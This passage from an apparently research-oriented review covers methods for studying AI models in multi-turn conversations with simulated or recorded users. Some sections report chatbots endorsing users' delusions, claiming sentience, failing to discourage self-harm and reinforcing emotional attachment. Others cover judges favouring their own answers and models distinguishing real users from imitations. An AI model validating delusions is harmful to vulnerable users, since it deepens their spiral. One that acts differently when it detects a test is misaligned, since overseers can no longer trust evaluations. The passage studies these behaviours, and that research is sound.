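(mA with B − mA with C) · (sB − sA) / |sB − sA|²

A's self-play endpoint has dropped out of the first factor, so this comparison also removes the false pull.

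### Recognizing the partner

A new partner writes different messages, but it may also change what the target infers about who it is talking to. A label alone can alter a model's behaviour. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round game in which each player could put up to 10 points per round into a shared pot. Some models were told that their opponent was "another AI agent" and others were told, falsely, that it was the same model as themselves. When told it was playing itself, GPT-4o contributed 2.25 points less per round if both players had instructions to favour the common good, and 2.98 points more if both had selfish instructions.

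These differences shrank to −0.47 and +0.15 after Long and Teplica rephrased the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasoning. For Llama 4, the difference under the cooperative instructions changed sign. Long and Teplica made all three changes at once, so it isn't clear which one mattered.

Models can sometimes recognize a partner without a label. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to name the family that had written a given text, and the models did best with their own family. They were right 33.8% of the time about models released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% of the time about newer ones. In any comparison of self-play with mixed-play, replacing a copy with another model therefore also removes a familiar style. Partners can also reveal what they are. In Ko and Geiping's debates, models that talked to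 Claude Haiku referred more to being an AI, so swapping in Haiku may also have revealed to the target what kind of speaker it faced.

The researcher can separate the effect of the partner's label from that of its messages by varying the two independently. The target talks to partner 1 or partner 2, and its system prompt names either one, regardless of which is present. If the target's behaviour changes with the name, recognition can explain the result. If it depends on the actual partner regardless of the name, the messages matter more.

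Masking removes the labels that tell an agent which answer is its own and which is its peer's. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied agents that saw their own previous answer beside a peer's and then answered again. When the two answers differed, they measured how often an agent switched to its peer's answer, minus how often it kept its own. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on a general-knowledge test, this gap was 0.608 with the labels and 0.024 without them, so the labels accounted for 0.584, nearly the whole gap.

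A model's writing may identify it even when its name is hidden. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that identified which of five chat models had written a text 97.1% of the time. Its accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the texts. This shows that the texts contain identifying clues, but the classifier was trained on 10,000 examples per model and can detect many clues that a model in conversation may miss.

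Models may also become easier or harder to identify as a conversation goes on. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that a classifier identified models from their fourth-turn answers with 85% accuracy, up from 59% in the second turn. By contrast, *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a fingerprinting score, on which 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.880 at the start to 0.775 after the sixth turn in 24-turn conversations between a small Qwen model and GPT-4.1 nano. Two models that talk to each other may come to sound alike, which would make both harder to identify.

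Having a third model paraphrase each of the partner's messages before the target reads it tests whether the target is reacting to familiar wording. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried something similar with models that judged their own answers against a competitor's. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognize it, and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so a drop in the answer's quality was probably not the reason.

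A more thorough rewrite, in which the judge paraphrased the competitor's answer into its own style, backfired and increased both recognition and self-preference. Mahbub and Feng think that once the differences in style were gone, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. A partner's opinions may therefore still identify it after a paraphrase has hidden its wording.

The rewriting model should be neither the target nor the partner, since a target that rewrites the messages would make every partner sound like itself. The researcher also has to check that the rewriting preserves the behaviour under study. If a paraphrase makes a gushing student sound calm, the tutor may praise less because it has less warmth to imitate, not because it no longer recognizes the student. Small synonym changes are safer because they can disguise the author while leaving the student sounding just as grateful.

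## Holding one side of the conversation fixed

Swapping partners shows how much a target's behaviour depends on who it talks to, but every new partner still reacts to the target. The researcher can prevent this by fixing some or all of the partner's messages in advance, as when the toy model holds the partner at 0. The table lists four ways to do this, from most to least controlled.

| Method | What stays fixed | What it estimates | How it fails |
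|---|---|---|---|
| Editing one turn | The whole history except one partner message | The effect of that message on the next reply | The edit changes more than the researcher intended |
| Replaying a recorded partner | All of the partner's messages | How the target behaves when the partner can't react | The messages stop fitting the target's replies |
| Following a script with limited branches | The partner's plan and its options at each step | The effect of the plan on the target | The target influences which messages it gets |
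| Exchanging a speaker midway | The conversation up to the exchange | The effect of the new speaker from then on | The new speaker inherits the old one's text, and both sides react again |

### Editing one turn

Suppose the maths tutor's tenth reply is gushing, and it follows a message from the student that reads "thank you so much, you're amazing!" The researcher changes that message to "ok, thanks", leaves the first nine exchanges alone, and has the tutor answer each version many times. In the earlier notation, this compares T( · | h₉, u₁₀) with T( · | h₉, u′₁₀), where u′₁₀ is the edited message. The histories are identical, so any difference in the replies beyond chance comes from the edit. The result supports a reply claim, but it doesn't show where the conversation would have gone next.

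In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) edited messages from people who had solved an Othello puzzle with help from GPT-5.5. The assistant always received the best next move, so its replies varied more in form than in correctness. People who asked for a move were far more likely to get one, and people who asked about a move they had already made were more likely to get a description of the board. These were only correlations, and people who asked for moves may also have faced different board positions or had different conversations up to that point.

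Li and colleagues first tried replacing the people with models. They ran 270 simulated conversations with varied personas and gave the models real messages whose style they could copy. Some of the human patterns reappeared, but one reversed. The assistant was less likely to name the best move when people thought aloud (an odds ratio of 0.44, where 1 means no difference), but more likely when simulated players did (2.22). The researchers think this is because the simulated players named specific squares more often and rarely did just one thing in a message. The researchers therefore kept the human conversations and changed one message at a time.

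GPT-5.6 Luna made the edits. For example, it changed "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?", and the assistant answered both versions with the same history and board. Such edits raised the share of replies that gave the best move from 46% to 94%, and the reverse edit lowered it from 94% to 74%. Changing a question about the next move to one about the last move raised the share that described the board from 16% to 94%, though in only 32 pairs. In larger sets of pairs, the three changes were 42, 22 and 65 percentage points.

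Three other assistants changed in the same direction:

| Assistant | Describes the board, before and after the edit | Gives the best move, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% → 100% | 15% → 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% → 64% | 33% → 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% → 94% | 46% → 94% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42% → 85% | 3% → 28% |

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemma answered the same 40 pairs of messages about the best move. When the message asked for a move outright, GPT-5.4 gave the best one in 88% of its replies, and the other two models did so in about 30%. The partner had no chance to react, so its reactions can't explain this gap. However, GPT-5.5 had written the earlier assistant replies, so the other models were continuing a conversation in its style.

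The reverse edit is a good check, since rewording alone is unlikely to raise the rate in one direction and lower it in the other. It also shows how an edit can change too much. To turn "Okay what should I do next?" into "Okay should I play a7 next?", the rewriting model has to add a move that the person never mentioned. If that is the best move, answering "yes" reveals it, which may be why the rate fell only to 74%. The result for board descriptions is less surprising than its size suggests, because "How did b7 turn out?" is nearly a request for one. A placebo edit, which rewords a message but keeps the same kind of question, would show how much the wording matters.

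### Replaying a recorded partner

A replay applies the same idea to a whole conversation. The researcher takes the partner's messages from a finished conversation and sends them to the target in their original order, whatever the target replies.

In a live replay, the target's new replies go into the history. With an asterisk for recorded text, each reply is

vₜ ~ T( · | u*₁, v₁, u*₂, v₂, …, u*ₜ)

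The target can build on its own earlier replies, so it can still drift. In a fixed-history replay, the original replies stay in the history, and the researcher scores each new reply and then discards it:

vₜ ~ T( · | h*ₜ₋₁, u*ₜ)

In effect, this tests each reply separately. The history always makes sense, but the target model didn't write the turns attributed to it.

Live replays tend to become incoherent. Suppose that in the original conversation the student asks "is it 12?", the tutor says yes, and the student writes "yay! you explain things so well". In the replay, a more careful tutor points out that the answer is 21, but the student's next message is the same. The tutor might repeat the correction, treat the message as sarcasm, or drop the matter and accept the thanks. The tutor's praise score for that turn now depends on how it handles a confusing student. The odd exchange also stays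 in the context and can affect every later reply.

A judge model can rate whether each recorded message makes sense after the new reply, which shows how soon the recorded messages stop fitting the conversation. Dropping the conversations that fail this check would leave those in which the new target replied much like the old one, making different targets look more alike than they are. It is safer to stop every replay at the same early turn, or to use messages that fit almost any reply, such as "ok, what about 3b?"

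A recording of the student also preserves the influence of the tutor it was talking to. If the student gushed because the first tutor did, the second tutor receives the same gushing in the replay. The researcher can therefore record the student once with tutor A and once with tutor B, then replay both recordings to both tutors. If A praises more than B with both recordings, A is probably the warmer tutor. If both tutors praise more in response to the student recorded with A, A's effect on the student explains part of the original difference.

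### Starting from real users' conversations

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used fixed-history replay to test how chatbots respond to people in a delusional spiral. They took 589 stretches of conversation, most about 20 messages long, from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. At each user message, the model under test read the original conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. A judge model checked the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

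Fixing the user's side lets every model answer the same messages from real people. A simulated user would struggle to invent such long and very personal conversations. It also means that no vulnerable person has to talk to an untested chatbot.

When the person's messages are fixed, nobody can see what they would have written next. If a model gently questions a belief in its second reply, the third user message still comes from someone whose chatbot had agreed with them. The test therefore can't show whether the model's reply would have stopped a spiral. Moore and colleagues add that the recorded replies may put a model in a situation it would never have reached by itself.

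The researchers also ran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, on the same histories. The rate of delusional behaviour was 86.2% in the original transcripts and 50.3% in GPT-4o's new replies. The researchers had selected these stretches because the original replies were harmful, so new replies were likely to be milder. The original chatbots may also have had system prompts or stored memories that the replay lacked.

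This changes how much progress newer models seem to have made. GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is 71 points below the rate in the original transcripts but only 35 points below GPT-4o's rate under the same conditions. About half of the apparent improvement therefore does not come from the newer model. Any replay study should include a control in which the original model answers its recorded partner again.

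Longer histories made GPT-5.4 behave worse. With 350 more messages before the selected stretch, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of its replies, up from 30.0%. Adding 100 messages raised its rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 points, even after adjusting for how often the earlier chatbot replies had shown the same behaviour. But those messages added both length and content, and separating the two effects would require neutral filler. Since all 18 people had reported harm, these percentages don't estimate the rates for ordinary users.

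### Comparing each turn with a reference model

In their study of simulated customers, Dongre and colleagues treated the customer models as the targets and fixed the replies of the service agent. The target and GPT-4.1 therefore had the same history at each turn, and the divergence between them was

Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) · log( qₜ(y) / pₜ(y) )

Here q is the target's probability for token y, p is GPT-4.1's, and the sum covers all tokens. D is zero when the two models assign every token the same probability. Because the agent's replies are fixed, a difference between two customers can't come from the agent treating them differently.

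However, D measures the distance between two models, not how far either has moved. If the target and GPT-4.1 both lose track of the customer's goal in the same way, D doesn't change. If only GPT-4.1 loses track of it, D can rise as though the target had drifted. The method therefore needs evidence that GPT-4.1 doesn't drift.

Dongre and colleagues report inconsistent figures for GPT-4.1's divergence from itself. They write that it stays below 0.05 over ten turns, but it is about 0.7 in the graph they cite, and a fitted value in one of their tables is 1.81. A probability distribution's divergence from itself is exactly zero, so these figures must include some other variation, perhaps between repeated calls or between histories.

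Other figures are also inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average divergence is 5.8 in one table and 0.42 in another. The fitted level of 20.4 for the same model is closer to the 17.5 from a separate task, so it probably describes that task and not the customer conversations. In that task, models kept rewriting a passage while the instructions became increasingly contradictory.

There is also a problem with their evidence that something pulls the divergence back to a stable level. In their fitted formula,

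Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ

they took a negative b as a sign of a restoring force. But suppose that D is pure noise around an average m, with no connection between one turn and the next. The expected next value is then always m, so the expected change is m − Dₜ, which gives a = m and b = −1. Without reminders, their estimates of b were −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −1.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. The results do suggest that divergence didn't keep growing in these short conversations, but noise would produce much the same slopes without any restoring force.

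The finding that reminders help has stronger support. A judge model that didn't use GPT-4.1's probabilities rated all three customer models higher when they received reminders of their goal. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average rose from 2.7 to 3.4 out of 5. To check GPT-4.1 as a reference, a researcher could run it twice on every history to measure the noise, repeat the analysis with a second reference model, and compare each model's answers with its own first-turn answers, as Luo and Laban do.

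### What a replay would add to the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift using the target's activations, the numbers each of its layers produces as it processes text. They averaged the activations over replies in which the model kept its usual assistant character, then subtracted the average over replies in which it played other characters, such as a pirate or a ghost. The difference is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

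One study paired three target models with three simulated users in conversations of up to 15 turns on four topics. The targets stayed close to their usual character when discussing coding and writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI. This happened with every combination of target and simulated user, so the habits of one user model can't explain it. But each user model had instructions about the topic, and a user who talks about a painful subject may open up further in response to sympathetic replies. The drift could therefore come from the topic, the target, or escalation between the target and the simulated user.

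To look for the cause, Lu and colleagues used an embedding of each user message to predict the position of the next reply. The embeddings explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the target had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest user message and much less on where the target was before.

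That may be right, but the analysis seems to have pooled all four topics. Messages about grief and messages about software bugs are easy to tell apart by their embeddings, and replies in therapy conversations were further from the assistant end on average. The topic alone could therefore explain part of the 53–77%. Predicting positions within single conversations would be a better test. Lu and colleagues also point out that the user's message depends on the earlier conversation.

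A single-turn test could separate the effect of the message from the effect of the history. The researcher takes a user message from turn 12 of a philosophy conversation and presents it after the original history, after a coding conversation of the same length, and with no history. If the reply is equally far from the assistant end each time, the message is enough to cause the shift. If the reply shifts that far only after the original history, the earlier text matters as well. A live replay of the whole conversation would then show whether the target drifts as much when the user can't react to it.

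Lu and colleagues did replay exact user messages, but to test activation capping, which stops a model's activations from moving too far from the assistant end. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that the two of them were uncovering something about AI consciousness, and Qwen 3 32B replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping and the same user messages, Qwen hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour, so the user's messages alone didn't determine the outcome. However, the replay can't show how the conversation would have gone with a capped model, because the recorded user keeps escalating no matter what Qwen writes.

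### Following a script with limited branches

A script can keep the partner's messages sensible by letting them depend on the target's replies in a few ways the researcher chooses in advance. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used such a script in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* to study what happens when a user reveals a task bit by bit.

They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into "shards". One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the goal and the melting. GPT-4o mini plays the user. It reveals at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that fits best and rewording it.

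The controls change how the same information arrives. The scores are averages out of 100 over four kinds of task.

| Condition | What the assistant receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Concatenated | All the shards in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Sharded | At most one new shard per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Recap | The sharded conversation, then all the shards again in a final message | 76.6 | 66.5 |
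| Snowball | One new shard per turn, plus all the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower in sharded conversations than with the full instruction. When the shards were concatenated, scores were about 95% of those with the full instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop. In one respect, the sharded condition made success easier, because the assistant could try several times and the conversation ended as soon as it got the answer right.

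The recap condition shows how much of the damage comes from the earlier conversation. Its final message holds the same information as the concatenated prompt, so the main difference is the text that comes before it. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with that text in its context. The full gap between the concatenated and sharded conditions is 32 points, so restating the facts recovered 18. The remaining 14 could be due to the extra length or to GPT-4o's own earlier answers. Laban and colleagues suspect the answers, because models often guessed before they had all the facts and then built on the guess. In coding and maths, conversations averaged 30.9 when the first attempt came in the opening fifth and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and replacing the early answers with neutral text would be a stronger test.

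Most of the drop came from inconsistency. For a given instruction, the models' best runs were only 16% worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled.

The researchers also checked the simulator by hand. They report inspecting 200 conversations, although the caption of their results table gives 100. The simulated user revealed exactly one shard in 96% of its messages, and errors invalidated about 2% of the conversations, far too few to explain the drop. The audit shows that the simulator followed its script, but it doesn't show whether people reveal a task this way.

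The strongest models in the study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, are now several generations old, so the 39% may not apply to current assistants. Moore and colleagues' results with GPT-5.4 suggest that long histories still affect newer models, but those results concern harmful replies, not task success. Laban and colleagues have released their code and data, so anyone can run the same conditions on a current model.

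*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney et al., 2026) used a looser script. Claude Sonnet 4 played one of four users who grow attached to a chatbot. Each user had a fixed opening message and instructions for the early, middle and late turns, and kept escalating even when the chatbot pushed back. The simulated user could stop early only if the chatbot had repeatedly refused, or had gone along so completely that there was nothing left to escalate. In the control conversations, the same user didn't escalate. When the user escalated in every way at once, six of the eight chatbots reinforced the attachment significantly more than in the control conversations.

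Claude Sonnet 4 still worded each message in response to the chatbot, so a warm chatbot may have faced a warmer user. The chatbots' averages also cover different parts of the script, because Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations almost always ended early after repeated refusals, while Gemini's usually went through the whole escalation. When Singh and colleagues filled in the missing turns in two ways, the same six chatbots still showed an increase. The choice of judge mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the main judge, and when GPT-5.2 judged the same transcripts, only four of the eight increases were significant.

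### Exchanging a speaker midway

Another model can take over either side of a conversation at any turn if it is given the text so far. Suppose the tutor's praise has climbed to 0.8 by turn ten. From that point, the researcher needs to continue the conversation many times in each of four ways: with the original pair, with a new student, with a new tutor, and with both replaced.

If replacing the student with a curt one lowers the praise to 0.3 by turn 15, while replacing the tutor leaves it at 0.8, the original student was probably keeping it high. This doesn't show who started it, because the tutor may have praised the student heavily first and made the student grateful, and that gratitude would now keep any tutor's praise high. Replacing the speaker at turn two in some runs and turn ten in others helps, because one speaker has had less time to change the other before an early replacement.

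The new tutor's context also contains ten gushing replies under its own "assistant" label, and it may continue in the same style. The praise would then stay high even though this tutor would not have reached that level on its own. The researcher can test for this by replacing the old tutor's replies with plainer versions that contain the same maths. A sudden change in the student's style could also affect the tutor, so some runs should replace the student with a different model that is equally grateful.

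The tutor's first reply to a new student is the easiest to interpret, because it amounts to a single-turn edit, in which the history stays the same and only one message changes. After that, the tutor and the new student influence each other's replies again.

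## Checking simulated users against people

Replays show how a target answers messages that a researcher has chosen, but a claim about people depends on what people would write. The direct test is to replace the simulated user with a person while keeping the target and the task the same.

### 451 people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran this test on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. In each task, an agent (a language model that can use software tools) helps a customer with a request such as changing a flight or returning an order. Usually another model plays the customer, following an instruction sheet. At the end, a program checks whether the company's database is in the expected state and gives a reward of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.

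The researchers gave the sheets to 451 people instead. Three separate groups covered the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then 31 models played the same customers with the same agent. The researchers summarized how closely each model resembled people with a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. The last two columns give the scores for people, found by comparing the three groups with one another, and for DeepSeek V3.1, the best simulator.

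| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Message length, politeness, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | How much the user reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, hedging, certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcome calibration | The agent's success rate on easy and hard tasks | 91.9 | 88.1 |
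| Evaluation | Survey ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The first four scores come from counting words and patterns. If a behaviour has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people did so in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. For outcome calibration, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap in success rates:

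calibration error = Σ (share of tasks at level b) × |success with simulator − success with people|

The score is 100 × (1 − calibration error).

The simulators were too cooperative. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, while GPT-4o did so in 1.0%. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered a request for details with just a name and a ZIP code, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote explanations in full sentences and needed three. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode".

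A single index can hide where a simulator matches people and where it doesn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as people had with one another, but an index of only 60.3, so its success rates were realistic even though its conversations were not. The index also compares averages, so a simulator that is always mildly polite could match a population in which half the people are very polite and half are curt.

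The biggest limitation is that the people were acting too. Unlike real customers, participants had to read what they wanted off a sheet, and they could misread it or forget a detail. The agent might then do exactly what the participant asked and still get a reward of 0. Participants judged 70.6% of the zero-reward conversations successful. Some may have missed the agent's mistakes, but others probably got what they had asked for. Part of the 14-point gap could therefore come from participants' slips rather than the simulators' cooperation. Someone with a real cancelled flight may also be angrier and more persistent than someone paid to imagine one.

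The researchers also kept only conversations that a judge model accepted as good role-play. One researcher labelled 51 conversations by hand and found 40 acceptable, but the judge had rejected 6 of those 40. A filter like this might remove some of the messy behaviour that makes people different from simulators.

### Which simulator, and which people?

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

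Jain and Sandhu (2026) found an even wider range in *UserProxyBench*. They ran an unchanged GPT-5.5 agent with seven simulators on 375 tasks in telecoms, airlines, retail and banking. The agent's mean reward was 0.644 with GPT-5.4-mini as the user and 0.796 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each task had only one run per simulator, so small differences may be chance, but a 15-point gap is too large to be chance. This gap is a pure partner effect, the kind a crossed design measures.

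The agent's success rate also varied between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues had participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of the retail tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although there were only 22 African American Vernacular English speakers in that age group. The overall difference between the two dialect groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

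The study doesn't show that dialect caused the gap, because all the Standard English speakers were white and all the others were Black, and the groups may have differed in how they read the task sheets as well as in how they wrote. The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators, which fits the suspicion that participants' mistakes lower the agent's score.

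Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks, but their method exaggerates the problem. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed in all five simulated runs, and found that the agent succeeded on these tasks 30.8% of the time with people. But a task with a true success rate of 30% has a 0.7⁵ chance, or about 17%, of five straight failures. Some tasks therefore landed in the hardest group by chance, and the agent would also have done better on them in a second set of runs with the same simulator. The comparison needs new simulated runs, separate from those used to classify the tasks. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap on tasks with 60% simulated success, where the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

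### The fault that task reward misses

Jain and Sandhu scored the simulators separately from the agent. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the simulator's private instructions into a checklist, another model reviewed the checklist, and Opus graded the conversation against it. A simulator passed only if it met every item that applied. The simulated user violated its instructions in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

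The most common violation was giving information too early, which happened in 480 conversations. Simulated users were instructed to wait for the agent to ask, but one opened a telecoms conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." Giving information early changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average. In 134 conversations, the simulated user abandoned or changed the goal, which lowered the success rate by about 52 points.

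The reward depends on the final state of the database. If the user abandons the goal, that state is wrong and the reward drops to 0. If the user volunteers a phone number, the agent can still reach the right state without having to ask for it. In successful conversations with an over-sharing user, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions. The reward was still 1, even though the agent skipped part of the work the task was meant to test.

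Two simulators can therefore produce the same agent reward while behaving differently. On the telecoms tasks, the agent's reward was 0.947 with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the simulator, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 74%. Even the checklist missed some faults. The simulator failed to take a required action in 54 telecoms conversations, and 23 of these passed every checklist item.

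Jain and Sandhu are clear that they measure obedience to instructions and not realism. Some real customers do give their phone number straight away.

### Why good assistants make poor users

Developers train assistants to be clear, complete and polite, and a model keeps those habits when it plays a user. When Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o reason about its role and then write as a maths student, its messages averaged 89.5 words, compared with 15.5 for real users.

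Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, offer an explanation. A base model, which has had no assistant training, learns to continue text by a huge number of different writers. Its prediction of the next message is roughly an average over the speakers, z, who might be writing:

P(message | history) = Σ P(message | history, z) × P(z | history)

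Assistant training pushes the model towards one consistent speaker, so most of this variety disappears. It also teaches the model to act on whatever is in its prompt. In one travel-planning task, the user had a private list of preferences, and the other speaker began by asking how they were. The person and the base model both said they were fine. The assistant-trained model said it was good and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Assistant-trained models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people.

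A more capable assistant does not necessarily simulate users better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on Zhou and colleagues' index, well below the 74.7 scored by the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI's models were an exception, since their scores tended to rise with general ability.

### Three remedies

The easiest remedy is to describe the user in more detail. Dou and colleagues extracted profiles from 909 real conversations about maths problems and writing tasks, including what the user knew, how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. With these profiles, the correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing.

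These are good results, but each profile came from a conversation that had already happened. If a student seemed confused because the tutor was bad, a description like "struggles with fractions" may carry some of the tutor's quality into the simulation. Testing profiles from one set of conversations on other people and other assistants would avoid this. More detail also isn't always better. In tutoring, a profile of interaction style alone worked best, and the simulators followed fewer of its traits when the researchers added more information.

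General instructions to act human have done worse. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated. It became less polite, as intended, but twice as uncertain as people, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Part of the drop comes from the formula, which subtracts many points for small changes in rare behaviours. Emotional wording fell from 1.3% of messages, the same as for people, to 0.7%, which lowered the score for that behaviour by 30 points out of 100. But the calibration error also rose from 0.18 to 0.29, which the formula for the word counts can't explain. Naming a nationality was no more reliable. Seshadri and colleagues gave GPT-4o a local name and city, which brought it closer to Indian participants but took it further from Kenyan ones.

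A second remedy is to train a model on real users' messages. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, did this with WildChat, a large collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Their simulators also write a private assessment of the assistant's last reply before writing the next message. The trained 12-billion-parameter model matched people's writing better than a prompted model of the same size (0.86 against 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match). That test used other conversations from WildChat, which favours a model trained on WildChat. On Dou and colleagues' conversations, which were not in its training data, the trained model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.40, compared with 0.30 for the prompted model.

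Yet the four specially trained simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best prompted models. One of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble with complicated role instructions. That seems plausible, because playing a customer with an order number, a budget and a second choice of keyboard is much more demanding than open-ended chat.

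The third remedy is to use a base model directly. Kang and colleagues compared base models' messages with people's, using a score that is 1 when two collections of text are indistinguishable. The base models scored 0.95 to 0.97. But base models can wander off the subject and lose track of a goal, so the researchers also tried a "tandem", in which a base model writes several candidate messages and an assistant-trained model picks one without editing it. This kept nearly all the variety, and the order of requests and answers came closer to that in human conversations. In most of these tests, however, the simulated user wrote only one message after a real human history, so the results don't show how well a base model or a tandem would imitate a person after 20 turns of reacting to a target.

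A simulator trained on user messages looks like the best starting point for studying drift in casual conversation. A prompted model with a profile is probably safer for tasks with many assigned details, and a tandem is worth trying in either case.

### Judging a simulator by the assistants it trains

In May 2026, Suh, Raj and colleagues proposed a more practical test in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, each with a different simulated user, and then had people use the trained assistants. All the main simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Some were only prompted to play a user, while another was trained further on WildChat users' messages.

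In the study with people, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns. They saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked one each time. Judge models also scored the assistants from 0 to 100 on their conversations with each simulator.

| Simulated user in training | Score with the prompted user | Score with the trained user | How often people preferred it to the original |
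|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Prompted user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

When tested with the prompted user, both trained assistants looked equally good and far better than the original. But people had no clear preference between the original and the assistant trained with the prompted user. That assistant had mostly learned to do well with the simulator used in its training. Testing it with a different simulator revealed part of this problem without human participants.

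Adding personas to the prompted simulator helped, but the trained simulator still produced the better assistant on a benchmark of real users' requests. Using a larger simulator brought a significant gain only when the simulator was trained rather than prompted.

Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulator, so their confidence intervals don't account for variation between training runs. The trained simulator's advantage was also much smaller when Naous and colleagues tried something similar with smaller models. On the same benchmark, their assistant met 40.6% of the requirements after training with an ordinary trained simulator and 39.8% after training with a prompted one, compared with 61.5% and 56.6% in Suh and colleagues' closest comparison. A simulator can also be useful for training without giving accurate measurements.

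### Can the target tell who is writing?

A target might also behave differently because it notices that its user is a model. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested how well Claude models can tell real user messages from imitated ones. According to the online summary *Section 7*, each model wrote the imitations from summaries of conversations, then tried to tell real transcripts from imitations. Mythos Preview scored 0.35 above chance, Opus 4.6 scored 0.19 above, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.13 above, and Haiku 4.5 was at chance (−0.01).

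Each model judged its own imitations, so the scores combine skill at detecting with skill at imitating. Mythos Preview wrote fairly convincing users, with typos, long file paths and unexplained commands, but still had the highest score, so detection seems to be improving faster than imitation. Having every model judge the same imitations would separate the two skills. The test also asked the models directly, and a model that can answer correctly when asked may not consider the question in an ordinary conversation.

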